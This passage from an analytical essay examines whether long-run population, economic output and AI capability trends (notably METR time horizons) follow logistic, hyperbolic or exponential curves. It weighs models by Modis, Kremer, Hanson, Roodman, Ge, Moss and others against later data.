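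Fisher and Severini note that Modis called his forecast of internet use notional and accepted that later data could change the curve. He also expected another S-curve to begin after about a decade of slow growth, particularly in countries that still lacked the infrastructure. This makes the theory more realistic but the ceiling less useful, because any growth beyond it could count as the start of a new S-curve.

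All these ceilings were too low, and Modis had explained in 2007 why that tends to happen. Fitting programs make an S-curve flatten as early and as low as the data allow, and noisy data make the bias worse. He tried to compensate by fitting each series several times and keeping the highest reasonable ceiling. Even so, his forecast for the number of American Nobel laureates was 18% too low ten years later.

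His method has also had successes. Using data up to 1988, he predicted that AIDS would level off at 2.3% of all US deaths. Its share did level off there around 1995, when many other forecasts were far higher, and then declined as treatments improved. A logistic can work well when it describes one process with a fairly stable limit and the data show the curve bending. Modis estimates that data from half of the curve, with an error of 10% on each point, determine the ceiling to within 20% at 95% confidence. A trend at 13% of its ceiling provides much less information about it, and a change in technology or infrastructure can raise the ceiling.

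The misses show that a good fit and a general law of growth are not enough to locate a ceiling in advance. Locating one also takes some knowledge of what sets the limit, such as a physical constraint or the number of people who could use a product. These quantities may still have ceilings. US internet use, for example, cannot pass 100%.

### How high the ceiling is

In a comment printed with Modis's chapter, Vinge asks what level of computing and software would be enough for superhuman intelligence, and whether progress will get that far. This is more useful than asking whether progress has a limit, since almost everyone in the debate agrees that it does. Ord lists six kinds of limit that could stop an intelligence explosion:

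- intelligence itself: even a perfect reasoner would have to run experiments, could lose an unfair game, and could not predict some chaotic systems
- resources: the solar system has one star out of about 200 billion in the galaxy, and reaching others takes a long time
- the type of hardware: the best possible silicon chip may fall far short of what physics allows
- the type of algorithm: the best possible neural network may make poor use of its computing power
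- training data: existing data contain little about some skills, especially those that people cannot easily put into words
- an earlier stall: the first AI system in the loop may have flaws that stop progress before any of the other limits matter

Ord doesn't say how high these ceilings are, and they could be very far apart. Limits on hardware, algorithms and data may also be temporary, because researchers can change the hardware, the algorithm or the source of data. That would start another S-curve, as Kurzweil expects.

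Physics limits how energy-efficient conventional computers can become. Takahashi (2023), in *Scenarios and branch points to future machine intelligence*, a translation of a 2018 paper, considers the minimum energy needed to erase one bit of information, which is about 3 × 10^−21 joules at room temperature. Switching one element of a modern computer takes about 10^−17 joules, so conventional computers could become at most a few thousand times as energy-efficient as they are now. Machines that avoid erasing information could exceed this limit, but nobody knows when they might be practical.

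Takahashi also describes an "upper-bound scenario", in which machines designed by people never reach human-level ability. Such a limit would rule out an intelligence explosion, but he argues that physics does not require it, since a brain performs about 10^16 calculations a second on roughly 10 watts.

In 2006 Modis extended Kurzweil's trend to 2045, allowed for less than hundredfold growth after that, and arrived at a limit of about 10^25 calculations a second for a supercomputer. He presented this as a refutation of Kurzweil's forecast of 10^50, but it is still a billion times Takahashi's figure for the brain. A ceiling that high would hardly prevent a takeoff, though it does not show that one will happen, because fast hardware does not guarantee intelligence.

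The effect of the ceiling is easiest to see by keeping the feedback the same and changing only the limit. Take the earlier example of AI research with a returns ratio of 1.4, in which the first doubling of software efficiency takes 4.5 months, and add the logistic's damping term:

dA/dt = kA^1.39(1 − A/M)

Here A is efficiency relative to today, and M is the ceiling.

| Months from now | Ceiling of 10 | Ceiling of 1,000,000 |
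|---|---|---|
| 6 | 2.2 | 2.6 |
| 12 | 5.2 | 13 |
| 18 | 8.6 | 1,900 |
| 24 | 9.8 | 1,000,000 |

With a ceiling of 10, the growth rate never rises more than about 20% above its starting value, because damping cancels most of the feedback before it can build up. The result looks much like an ordinary S-curve. With a ceiling of a million, growth becomes up to 96 times as fast before it slows down, so the curve includes a takeoff even though it also levels off.

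At its fastest, the higher curve doubles in less than two days, which is probably unrealistic because training and testing a new system take time. Even if no doubling took less than a month, efficiency would come close to the ceiling in about two and a half years.

Ord considers a similar sequence plausible. Progress begins at the pace of human research and speeds up as AI takes over the work. Once the feedback loop cannot get any shorter, progress continues as a faster exponential and finally levels off.

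## What long-run economic and population data show

World population has already gone through part of the sequence Ord describes. Its growth rate rose for thousands of years and has been falling since about 1970. Growth in world output sped up along with population growth but has slowed much less. People who expect a takeoff, continued exponential growth or saturation can each find a stretch of this record that resembles the curve they expect.

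### A hyperbola for world population

In 1960 the physicist Heinz von Foerster, with Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot, published a formula that makes world population infinite on Friday, 13 November 2026:

population = 179 billion / (2026.87 − year)^0.99

Willms's *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?* recounts an earlier fit of a hyperbola to 24 estimates of world population from the time of Christ to 1958. The curve's growth exponent is almost exactly 2.

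Roodman (2020) explains in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* that exponential growth doesn't require people to affect one another. If two separate populations each grow at 1% a year, their total does too. But people compete for resources, which slows growth, and copy each other's innovations, which speeds it up. Von Foerster and colleagues assumed that copying had the stronger effect, so a larger population would grow at a higher rate.

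The exact date of 13 November 2026 was a joke. In Gibbs (2026), *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026*, the mathematical biologist Joel Cohen points out that 13 November was von Foerster's birthday and that the fitted date had a margin of error of five and a half years either way. The curve still fit population data well for three decades after 1960.

| Year | World population (billions) | Formula (billions) |
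|---|---|---|
| 1900 | 1.6 | 1.5 |
| 1960 | 3.0 | 2.8 |
| 1990 | 5.3 | 5.0 |
| 2010 | 7.0 | 10.9 |
| 2020 | 7.9 | 26.6 |

A historian whom Gibbs interviewed dates the formula's failure to around 1993, and Willms found population still above the curve in 1994. But Roodman's *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020) reports that population growth had already peaked in 1968, at 2.1% a year. The dates differ because a total reacts slowly to a change in its growth rate, so the break appeared in the total about twenty years late. By 1985 the formula required growth of 2.4% a year, and the actual rate was about 1.8%. Population stayed above the curve for several more years because it had grown faster than the formula predicted in the 1950s and 1960s.

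### More people, more ideas

Von Foerster's group gave no economic reason for the hyperbola. Kremer (1993), in *Population Growth and Technological Change*, derived one from two assumptions. The first is that everyone can use a new idea, however many people already use it. If each person is equally likely to invent something, a population twice as large improves its technology twice as fast:

growth rate of A = gP

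Here A is the level of technology, P is population and g is research output per person. The second assumption comes from Thomas Malthus. People have more surviving children when income rises, until there are so many people that income falls back to its old level. On a fixed amount of land, output is AP^α, with α below 1 because land is scarce, so income per person is AP^(α−1). For that to stay constant,

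growth rate of P = (growth rate of A) / (1 − α)

Putting the two together gives

dP/dt = gP² / (1 − α)

This is the hyperbola with a growth exponent of 2. More people produce more ideas, and more ideas feed more people.

Kremer tested the prediction on population estimates from one million BC to 1990. Each additional billion people was associated with annual population growth that was about 0.52 percentage points higher. When he estimated the growth exponent from the data instead of fixing it, he got values between 1.9 and 2.4, depending on the method and the period.

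Kremer's other test compares isolated regions instead of relying on a long series of dates. Around 10,000 BC, rising seas cut off the Americas, Australia, Tasmania and tiny Flinders Island from the Old World and from one another. If more people produce more ideas, the larger regions should have advanced faster. By 1500 the Old World was the most technologically advanced, followed by the Americas, with their farming and cities, and then by Australia. Tasmanians lacked even the boomerang, and the last people on Flinders Island had died out thousands of years earlier. Kremer puts the chance of this exact order at 1 in 120 if population made no difference.

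That is impressive for five data points, but the regions also differed in climate and in the plants and animals that people could domesticate. The simple model also badly underpredicts the population density of the Americas in 1500, giving about 0.06 people per square kilometre when the estimate is 0.36.

### Why population left the hyperbola

The physicist Sergey Kapitsa treated the slowdown as a transition to a stable population. On a simple hyperbola that diverges at time T, population grows by C/(T − t)² a year, where C is a constant. Kapitsa added one term:

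dN/dt = C / ((T − t)² + τ²)

Far from T, the extra term τ² has little effect and the curve is hyperbolic. Near T, it keeps the denominator above zero, so annual growth peaks and then declines. With the values from a 1996 version (τ = 42 years, T = 2007 and C = 186 billion), population levels off at about 14 billion. The curve is S-shaped but isn't a logistic, since its early part is much closer to a hyperbola than to an exponential.

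Kapitsa's formula gives 8.8 billion people for 2026, compared with an actual figure of about 8.3 billion. That is much closer than a prediction of infinity, but the formula's ceiling looks too high, since the United Nations projected in 2024 that population would peak at a little over 10 billion in the 2080s. The formula describes the slowdown but doesn't explain it, because τ is fitted to the data.

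Kremer argues that the feedback between population and technology eventually weakened itself. Technology kept improving faster, but people can only have children so quickly, so income per person rose once population could no longer keep up. More money leads to more surviving children when incomes are low, but at high incomes people tend to have fewer, partly because their time is worth more and they invest more in education. Population growth then falls while technology continues to improve.

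The evidence favours this account over a shortage of food or land, because birth rates fell first in countries that were getting richer. Cohen, quoted by Gibbs, likewise criticises the 1960 formula for not allowing for people choosing smaller families. The equation does leave this out, but von Foerster and his colleagues discussed cutting the average family to just over two children, and Rocha argues in *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster's “doomsday” equation* (2026) that they never expected the doomsday to happen.

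Slower population growth might not mean slower progress. Sandberg describes the systems theorist Francis Heylighen's suggestion that parents switched from having many children to investing more in each one, so that better-educated people could keep technology accelerating. In that case, income per person in the richest countries should have grown faster and faster, but Davidson (2021) notes in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* that its growth rate has been constant for 150 years.

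Kremer's feedback can explain both patterns. For most of history, extra output led to more people, who produced more ideas. After the demographic transition, when families became smaller, extra output mostly made people richer. Davidson thinks AI could restore the older pattern if it does the work of people, because an economy could again turn output into more workers.

### Doubling times for world output

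Output is a better guide to technology than population once incomes start to rise. Christiano's post *Hyperbolic growth* lists how long each doubling of world output has taken since the year 0, using estimates compiled by the economist Brad DeLong.

| Doubling ended in | Years it took |
|---|---|
| 1000 | 1,000 |
| 1570 | 600 |
| 1765 | 200 |
| 1860 | 100 |
| 1900 | 40 |
| 1940 | 40 |
| 1960 | 20 |
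| 1975 | 15 |
| 1995 | 20 |

Up to 1975, each doubling took on average about 55% as long as the one before, which corresponds to a growth exponent of about 1.9. The next two doublings each took longer than the one before. Someone looking at the whole table could expect a takeoff, while someone looking only at the years since 1940 would probably expect steady exponential growth or a gradual slowdown. AI Impacts' *Historical economic growth trends* finds it unclear which of the two periods should guide forecasts.

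### Hanson's growth modes

Hanson (1998), in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, fits the same kind of data with three exponentials instead of one accelerating curve. His preferred version, revised in 2000, has these modes:

| Mode | Doubling time | Became dominant |
|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 224,000 years | about 2,000,000 BC |
| Farming | 909 years | about 4900 BC |
| Industry | 6.3 years | 2020 |

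In Hanson's model, the world is still in the middle of a slow transition to an industrial economy that doubles every 6.3 years, a pace world output has never sustained for long. The model has a separate parameter for how abrupt each transition is. Farming replaced hunting fairly abruptly, since both needed the same land and labour. The shift from farming to industry was more gradual because better farming freed workers for factories, and factories made better farm tools.

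Hanson preferred the exponential modes partly because they fit better. Their average error is 1.7%, compared with 10% for the best hyperbola, in which output becomes infinite in 2004. Another reason was that economists and historians already describe single periods as exponential. But his model has eight adjustable numbers and a hyperbola has three, so a closer fit is not surprising.

A fairer test is to fit the model to old data and see what it predicts. Hanson did this with data up to 1900. A simpler version, which adds up four exponentials, predicted that output would grow 35-fold by 2000, and it grew 37-fold. His preferred version predicted only 22-fold growth. With its published values, which were fitted to nearly all the data, the preferred version predicts that output would grow about 2.7-fold between 2000 and 2019. According to Roodman, output only doubled.

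Hanson bases his forecast of another jump on the ratios between these modes' growth rates. The economy grew about 250 times as fast under farming as under hunting, and about 140 times as fast under industry as under farming. If the next jump is of similar size, output would double about every one to two weeks. *A note on historical economic growth* describes Hanson's paper as the main attempt to explore whether an even faster mode is possible.

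The timing of the next growth mode is much less certain than its speed. If the industrial economy had grown only as much as the hunting or farming economy did before the next mode began, that mode would have arrived in 1976 or 1996. Other ways of comparing the modes give 2067, 2075 or 2120. Both twentieth-century dates passed without a new mode, so the later dates don't deserve much confidence either.

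Hanson's model also resembles a hyperbola across its growth modes. Growth is exponential within each mode, but after output has grown a few hundredfold, a new mode begins and growth speeds up by a factor of roughly the same size. Smoothing out these jumps gives a growth exponent of about 1.9. Roodman points out that an endless series of them would reach a singularity, because each mode would be so much shorter than the last. Hanson doubts that many more jumps could occur before growth hits physical limits.

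### Roodman's model with random shocks

Plagues, wars and lucky inventions have lasting effects. A plague that delays an invention, for example, also delays everything the invention would have led to. A simple curve with an error added to each observation leaves out these effects, because in it a shock in one century has no effect on the next. Roodman therefore built a model in which the growth rate depends on the size of the economy and random shocks carry forward.

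From data on output since 10,000 BC, Roodman estimated that the economy's growth rate is proportional to output raised to the power 0.55, which gives a growth exponent of 1.55. Each doubling of output therefore raises the growth rate by 46%. In simulations that start in 10,000 BC, the timing of an explosion in output depends heavily on chance. Roodman shows twenty simulated histories. Output explodes by 3000 BC in one of them and has not exploded by AD 5000 in others.

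When the model starts from the actual output of 2019, however, an explosion is practically certain. The median date is 2047, with a 95% confidence range of 16 years either way. This range covers only the uncertainty in the model's estimated parameters. Random shocks could move the date in any single history further than that, and the equation could be wrong. Roodman sees the result as a sign that the world economy is less stable than the last two centuries suggest, and that it could either grow enormously or collapse. He does not believe that output will become infinite.

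Roodman also calculated each observation's percentile among the outcomes the model would have predicted from earlier data. If the model were right, these percentiles should be spread evenly from low to high. Instead, output in 1820, 1870 and 1913 was in the top tenth of predictions, and all four observations since 1990 were low. The high values suggest that the Industrial Revolution was a break from the earlier trend, as in Hanson's account, rather than chance variation around a smooth curve.

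Slow recent growth is a problem for the forecast of a singularity in 2047. On a hyperbola with Roodman's exponent that diverges in that year, output would have grown by about 6.5% a year in 2019, but actual growth averaged only about 3.7% a year from 2000 to 2019. If a hyperbola with the same exponent starts from that average in 2019, the singularity moves to about 2069, and the date will keep getting later if growth keeps falling short.

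### How much the ancient data can bear

Roodman estimated world output in 10,000 BC at $1.6 billion by multiplying an estimated population of four million by a subsistence income of $400 a year. Most estimates of output before about 1800 are likewise population estimates multiplied by a fairly constant income per person, so the output and population series are not independent evidence of acceleration.

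The population figures are uncertain too. Kremer, Hanson and Roodman all rely heavily on an atlas by Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones, who used censuses from Rome and China where they could. They admitted that their figures for earlier periods were hypothetical, but said they had not often "just pulled numbers out of the sky."

A single wrong population estimate can make growth seem to slow when it actually sped up. Kremer uses figures of 50 million people in 1000 BC, 170 million in AD 1 and 265 million in AD 1000. These imply that growth slowed from 0.12% a year before AD 1 to 0.04% after it. If the true figure for AD 1 were 85 million, growth would have sped up from 0.05% to 0.11%. A twofold error is quite possible for that date.

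Kremer replies that random errors should work against his result. If an estimate is too low, the growth measured after it is too high, which makes small populations appear to grow fast. This is a good answer to the charge that noise created the whole pattern, but not to the possibility that the estimators shared an idea of what early growth looked like. Kremer thinks, however, that McEvedy and Jones leaned towards bursts of growth followed by pauses rather than a hyperbola.

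Ben Garfinkel, in *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, doubts that these estimates can support the claim that growth accelerated smoothly before the Industrial Revolution. A commenter on the post who defends statistical models warns that a curve with an unexplained error term can fit anything, but concedes that "the data are so bad" that advanced mathematics may add little to an ordinary argument.

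The uncertainty is much smaller for the last two centuries, and such errors are too small to explain the acceleration over the whole record. If world output had always grown at 3% a year to reach its 2019 level, it would have been as low in the mid-seventeenth century as it is estimated to have been in 10,000 BC.

### Nordhaus's tests and current growth

In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2021), the economist William Nordhaus asked what modern data should look like if computers were about to cause a singularity. If machines can easily replace workers, firms should use ever more computing as it gets cheaper. Productivity growth should then speed up, capital should grow faster than output, and a growing share of income should go to the owners of capital instead of workers.

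Most of these signs were missing from the US data. Capital's share of income was rising, but so slowly that it would take about a century to reach the level associated with a singularity in the model. These tests are more useful than fitting another curve to estimates for ancient times, because they check the mechanism and use good data. But the data predate the recent advances in AI, and a trend measured before machines could do most office work may be of little use in predicting what happens afterwards.

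AI had not visibly changed the growth of world output by 2025. According to the International Monetary Fund, output grew by a little over 3% in both 2024 and 2025, compared with an average of about 3.7% from 2000 to 2019. US labour productivity grew by roughly 2.5% a year over the same two years, a little above its average since the Second World War. AI may have contributed, but productivity grew even faster between 1995 and 2004, as firms adopted computers and the internet, before its growth slowed again.

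A single year of fast growth would not show that the long-run trend has risen. World output grew by about 6% in 2021 because it was recovering from the pandemic. If ordinary causes move world growth up or down by about 1.5 percentage points in a typical year, and AI permanently added half a point, it would take about 36 years for average growth to be clearly above the old trend by the usual statistical standard. An increase of two points would be clear within about three years.

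The recent figures are therefore strong evidence that no economic takeoff of the kind Christiano defined was under way by 2025, since that would have required growth of about 19% a year. They are only weak evidence against a takeoff still confined to AI companies. METR estimated that the pace of research at Anthropic had doubled, but the effect on the world economy would be far too small to show up in these figures.

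### What one history can decide

Long-run data rule out the view that growth has always been exponential at the same rate. They are much weaker evidence on whether growth has followed a hyperbola or a series of modes, because there have been only two great transitions from the start of farming onward, farming itself and the Industrial Revolution. People in the Old World and the Americas took up farming separately, so that transition was probably not a fluke. The Industrial Revolution started once and then spread, so nobody can tell whether it was due at about that time or could have come a thousand years later.

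Long-run data can't show whether growth was heading for a singularity. Roodman describes a 1988 model by the demographer Ronald Lee in which population and technology speed up each other's growth. Both follow double exponentials, which never reach infinity in a finite time. Such a curve could be very hard to distinguish from a hyperbola over the observed range with data this poor.

The slowdown since 1970 is well documented and is a good reason to be wary of extending the older trend. But it is stronger evidence that population is saturating than that technology is. If Kremer and Davidson are right about the cause, growth stopped accelerating because richer people had fewer children. AI Impacts notes that this kind of limit might not apply if machines could replace human labour. The historical data include no workers like AI systems, whose copies could multiply as fast as companies could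 build computers to run them.

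## Fitting curves to recent AI progress

AI has barely shown up in figures for the world economy, but AI systems have improved fast enough for researchers to fit curves to their test results. METR's time horizon, which has one of the longest records, rose from 2 seconds for GPT-2 in 2019 to about a working week for the leading models in November 2026, or roughly 16 doublings. People disagree about whether the doublings are speeding up, keeping a steady pace or coming to an end.

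### How METR estimates a time horizon

METR uses self-contained tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity that a program can score automatically. It pays skilled professionals to attempt them, and takes the geometric mean of the successful times as the length of each task. If nobody has completed a task, an expert estimates its length. Each AI system then attempts every task several times, and METR fits a curve to its results:

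success rate = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is the length of the task, h is the time horizon, and β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the success rate is 50%. The same curve gives the horizon for any other success rate. For Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, the 50% horizon is about 12 hours and the 80% horizon is a little over one hour.

A time horizon measures task difficulty, and AI systems usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people. It also averages over tasks that vary a lot. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the example of GPT-5, whose horizon is 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeds at about a third, always fails at another third, and has mixed results on the rest.

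The logistic curve in this formula describes how one system's success depends on task length, not whether AI progress levels off over time. To track that progress, METR plots each system's horizon against its release date and fits a second curve through the points. Most of the dispute is about this second curve.

### A faster trend since 2023

METR first estimated a doubling time of about seven months in March 2025. In January 2026, *Time Horizon 1.1* revised the estimates, using 228 tasks instead of 170 and twice as many tasks of eight hours or more.

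| Models included | Doubling time, original tasks | Doubling time, revised tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

METR did not retest the oldest models, so the revised figure for 2019 onwards combines old and new estimates. A doubling time of 196 days means growth of about 3.6-fold a year, while 89 days means about 17-fold.

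Part of the apparent speed-up comes from the choice of tasks. The revision lowered the horizons of two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised GPT-5's by 55%, which made the line from GPT-4 to GPT-5 steeper. But growth on the original tasks was also faster in later years.

Superexponential growth would produce shorter doubling times, but so would a single switch from a slower exponential to a faster one around the time companies began training models to reason step by step. The doubling time would keep shrinking only if growth were superexponential.

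The latest figure doesn't show the doubling time getting shorter. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal 2026) reports that time horizons in METR's November 2026 update double every 3.6 months, or about 110 days. This is close to the earlier estimates for recent years and no shorter than the 89-day estimate for the period since 2024. The update again used a different set of tasks, so the comparison could easily hide a modest acceleration.

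### When the tasks run out

By early 2026 the best models could do most of METR's tasks. A benchmark is saturated when systems do so well on it that their scores no longer show which is better. On METR's test, saturation mostly makes the estimates very uncertain, whereas on a test scored in percentages it would look like a plateau.

METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the revised tasks. None of these tasks is longer than 30 hours, and METR had timed people on only five of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for Claude Opus 4.6's horizon. METR tested an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in March 2026 and added it to its chart in May. The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos* reports a horizon of at least 16 hours for that version,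 with an interval of 8.5 to 55 hours.

Results this close to the limit also depend on the method of analysis. In a research note for METR, the statistician Alexander Barry replaced all of Opus 4.6's results on tasks under 15 minutes with successes. This could only improve its record, yet its estimated horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. Its occasional failures on these easy tasks had made the fitted curve too shallow, which pushed the 50% point further out. Leaving out the tasks METR had made public lowered the horizon to about 7 hours. Correcting for errors in the estimated task lengths could lower the 12-hour figure by 25% to 40%, though Barry considers this adjustment very uncertain.

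The doubling time is more reliable than the individual horizons, because an error that multiplies every horizon by the same factor moves the whole line up or down without changing its slope. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, included the uncertainty in the human times and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. A systematic error in those times could still make the horizons wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The analysis also could not test whether METR used stronger professionals to time the harder tasks, an important bias that would make those tasks look too short and growth in recent horizons look too slow.

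### An S-curve with its turning point in June 2025

Ge and colleagues fitted an S-curve to METR's original estimates for 15 leading models, the newest of which was GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. The curve's inflection point is 6 June 2025, so on this fit, the fastest growth was over when they published their analysis in February 2026.

They also propose a model with two parts:

horizon = c × base × (1 + g × reasoning)

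"Base" is what a model can do without step-by-step reasoning, and "reasoning" is how well it has learned to reason. The constants c and g set the size of each contribution. Each part follows its own logistic curve, and the reasoning part counts only for models trained to reason, beginning with OpenAI's o1-preview in September 2024. In the fit, base ability reaches its inflection point on 21 November 2024 and reasoning on 6 June 2026.

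On this account, base models were levelling off when reasoning arrived and kept overall growth going. Ge and colleagues conclude that forecasting continued exponential growth means forecasting further breakthroughs on the scale of reasoning. Their view resembles Kurzweil's cascade of technologies, except that it doesn't assume a successor will arrive.

They support the model with a theorem about several S-curves multiplied together. The product grows exponentially at first, slows as each component passes its inflection point, and levels off after the last one. In this simplified version the growth rate can only fall, whereas METR found faster growth after 2023. The fitted model can include a period of faster growth, because reasoning has little effect until it arrives and then multiplies everything else.

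### Why the longest horizons dominate the fit

The single S-curve fits much better than METR's exponential by the measure Ge and colleagues use, mean squared error (27 compared with 340). But they calculated these errors from the horizons themselves, apparently in minutes, while METR fits its curve to the logarithms of the horizons.

This choice gives the latest models nearly all the influence over the fit. The first version of GPT-4 had a horizon of 5.4 minutes, so a curve that put it at zero would add a squared error of only 29. A curve that missed GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's horizon of 173 minutes by just 20% would add about 1,200. The S-curve's typical error is about five minutes, so it could be badly wrong about every model before 2024 and still score well.

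A single miss of 71 minutes would also be enough to produce the exponential's total error. METR's 95% interval for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max runs from 81 to 411 minutes, so ordinary measurement error in one or two recent models could explain the S-curve's better fit.

When errors are measured in logarithms, a twofold error counts the same for a two-second horizon as for a two-hour one. This suits a test of exponential growth, which is a claim about ratios, but it gives GPT-2 as much influence as the newest model. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that their comparison is unfair because the curves were fitted in different ways and tested on the data used to fit them. They present the S-curve as a plausible alternative rather than a forecast.

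### The ceiling it implies

Even so, the single S-curve implies a ceiling of twice its level at the inflection point, 6 June 2025, which can be checked against later measurements. OpenAI's o3, released seven weeks before that date, had a horizon of 94 minutes on the original tasks, and Grok 4, released five weeks after it, had one of 109 minutes. The curve must therefore have been at roughly 100 minutes at the inflection point, which puts the ceiling at about 200 minutes, or a little over three hours.

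| Model | METR's estimate | 95% interval | Relative to the ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5, original tasks | 4.8 hours | 1.8 to 21 hours | 1.4 times |
| Claude Opus 4.5, revised tasks | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12 hours | 1.6 times |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | about 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours | 3.6 times |
| Claude Mythos Preview | at least 16 hours | 8.5 to 55 hours | at least 4.8 times |

METR added Opus 4.5 to its chart on 19 December 2025, seven weeks before the date on the paper by Ge and colleagues. That estimate alone did not refute the S-curve, because its interval includes the curve's ceiling of about 200 minutes, but the estimates for the two later models did. The revised tasks tend to give longer horizons, but the largest increase for any model was 55%. Raising the ceiling by that much would put it at only about five hours, well below even the low end of the interval for Mythos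 Preview.

The two-part model's forecasts were also too low. Ge and colleagues report that they stay close to METR's original exponential until about July 2026. Extending that exponential from GPT-5.1-Codex-Max gives a time horizon of a little over four hours for March 2026, about half the low end of METR's interval for Mythos Preview. The model cannot predict when a breakthrough will occur, so one could attribute the gap to a new breakthrough only in hindsight. Modis's earlier S-curves for other technologies had the same weakness.

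METR rejects a logistic trend because it has seen no sign of growth slowing. Like Sandberg and colleagues, it also points out that early data barely constrain a logistic curve's ceiling. This is a good reason to distrust any particular estimate of the ceiling, including a very high one, but it is not evidence that there is no ceiling.

### Four trends that fit equally well

In *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, Moss (2026) reanalysed the data with item response theory, which examiners use to estimate students' ability and the difficulty of questions together. METR's formula treats all tasks of the same length as equally hard. In Moss's model, difficulty rises with the logarithm of the time humans take, but one task can be harder than another of the same length.

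He then modeled AI ability over time with four different trends. Linear growth in ability means exponential growth in the horizon. Quadratic growth makes the horizon superexponential, a power law can make it either faster or slower than exponential, and a saturating trend has a ceiling. All four fit about equally well, but their forecasts differ widely. The table gives the average date at which the 50% horizon reaches each length, with 95% intervals.

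| Trend in ability | One month | 125 years |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | September 2028 (March 2028 to May 2029) | July 2032 (June 2031 to October 2033) |
| Power law | January 2028 (May 2027 to January 2029) | June 2030 (December 2028 to January 2033) |
| Quadratic | November 2027 (March 2027 to October 2028) | December 2029 (July 2028 to March 2032) |
| Saturating | almost never | almost never |

Moss also fitted a trend with a singularity at an unknown date. The Bayesian analysis started with a range of plausible dates, which hardly changed when METR's data were added. The data therefore contained almost no information about whether or when a singularity would come.

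A METR researcher replied that data going back to GPT-2 would favour exponential growth or a slightly faster power law. When Moss added the older models, the four trends still fitted about equally well, though a single smooth curve matched the change of pace around 2024 poorly. The intervals in the table are probably too narrow, because Moss treated the human times as exact.

Later results allow a rough check. Assuming linear growth in ability, Moss estimated a doubling time of 4.3 months. Applied to Opus 4.5's 5.3 hours in November 2025, that rate gives about 37 hours a year later. In METR's November 2026 update, GPT-6 Astra could complete tasks that take people about a work week, which is close to that figure. This fits steady exponential growth well, but a mildly superexponential curve, or a saturating one with a high enough ceiling, would have given a similar number.

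Moss and METR also disagreed about the 80% horizon. METR had put Claude 3.7 Sonnet's at about 15 minutes, while Moss calculated less than one minute for a randomly chosen task. Some tasks are far harder than others of the same length, which lowers the average success rate. Barry agreed with Moss's definition but got 80% horizons about twice as long as METR's. He suspected that Moss had counted errors in the estimated task lengths as real differences in difficulty. The disagreement has little effect on forecasts, because changing the definition shifts the whole trend line.

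### Whether every doubling is the same size

METR's chart gives every doubling the same height, whether from 4 minutes to 8 or from 4 hours to 8. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Berkeley statisticians Drew Nguyen and William Fithian tested whether these steps are equally hard for AI. They allowed for a curved relation between how long a task takes people and how difficult it is for AI, and found that the curve was nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes. A task that takes a person 20 minutes is hardly more difficult for an AI system than one that takes 3 minutes. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

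Their model predicts success on unseen tasks better than METR's approach does, with most of the improvement coming from AI models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes. They do not dispute the exponential trend. They estimate the horizons without using release dates, so the method itself does not force the points onto a straight line.

They are less confident about longer tasks. Outside the flat stretch, difficulty rises roughly in proportion to the logarithm of human time, but there is no strong reason to expect this to continue beyond 30 hours. If week-long and month-long tasks were about equally difficult for AI, horizons would rise quickly from a week to a month with little improvement in ability. If difficulty rose more steeply, the trend would appear to slow.

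### How the measure can make the curve

Nguyen and Fithian also estimated each system's ability directly, on a scale that doesn't involve minutes. Once rescaled, these estimates match the logarithms of METR's horizons almost perfectly. The same progress is therefore nearly linear on the ability scale and nearly exponential when converted into human time.

The progress of chess programs can be described as roughly linear gains in rating or as exponential gains in the odds of winning. Ord thinks it is unclear which description is better. Overall measures of AI progress have the same problem, and there is little agreement on which scale is the natural one.

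Taking logarithms turns an exponential into a straight line and can turn a superexponential curve into an exponential. It cannot remove a singularity, because if a quantity passes every finite level before some date, its logarithm does too. Switching to a measure with an upper limit, however, can remove one. Ord's example compares the percentage of tasks a system gets right with the time it works between failures, for a system that starts with a 90% success rate and improves by one percentage point a year.

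| Year | Success rate | Average number of tasks per failure |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 10 |
| 5 | 95% | 20 |
| 8 | 98% | 50 |
| 9 | 99% | 100 |
| 9.9 | 99.9% | 1,000 |
| 10 | 100% | infinite |

The last column follows a hyperbola with a growth exponent of 2 and a singularity in year 10. In the middle column, the system simply reaches a perfect score. Ord calls this a coordinate singularity, a term from physics for a singularity that comes from how people measure something.

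Ord considers METR's time horizon somewhat like the last column. If a long task is a chain of steps and any mistake is fatal, a system that gets each step right 99% of the time has an even chance of finishing 69 steps. At 99.9% it has an even chance of finishing 693. An improvement of less than one percentage point per step has multiplied the horizon by ten. (Real systems can often notice and fix their mistakes, so the relation is looser in practice.)

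This weakens the argument by Kwa and colleagues that horizons must eventually grow faster than exponentially. They may be right about the horizon, but Ord points out that a system would have an infinite horizon if it were perfectly reliable on just the kinds of task in the benchmark. Such a system might still be poor at learning from experience or at creative work, and another system might solve much harder problems with less computing power. A vertical asymptote in METR's chart would therefore not necessarily mean an intelligence explosion.

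### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI's Capabilities Index avoids some of these difficulties because it combines many benchmarks and does not convert the result into human time. It uses item response theory, so its scores resemble chess ratings, and steady progress appears as a straight line. But a score has no obvious meaning by itself.

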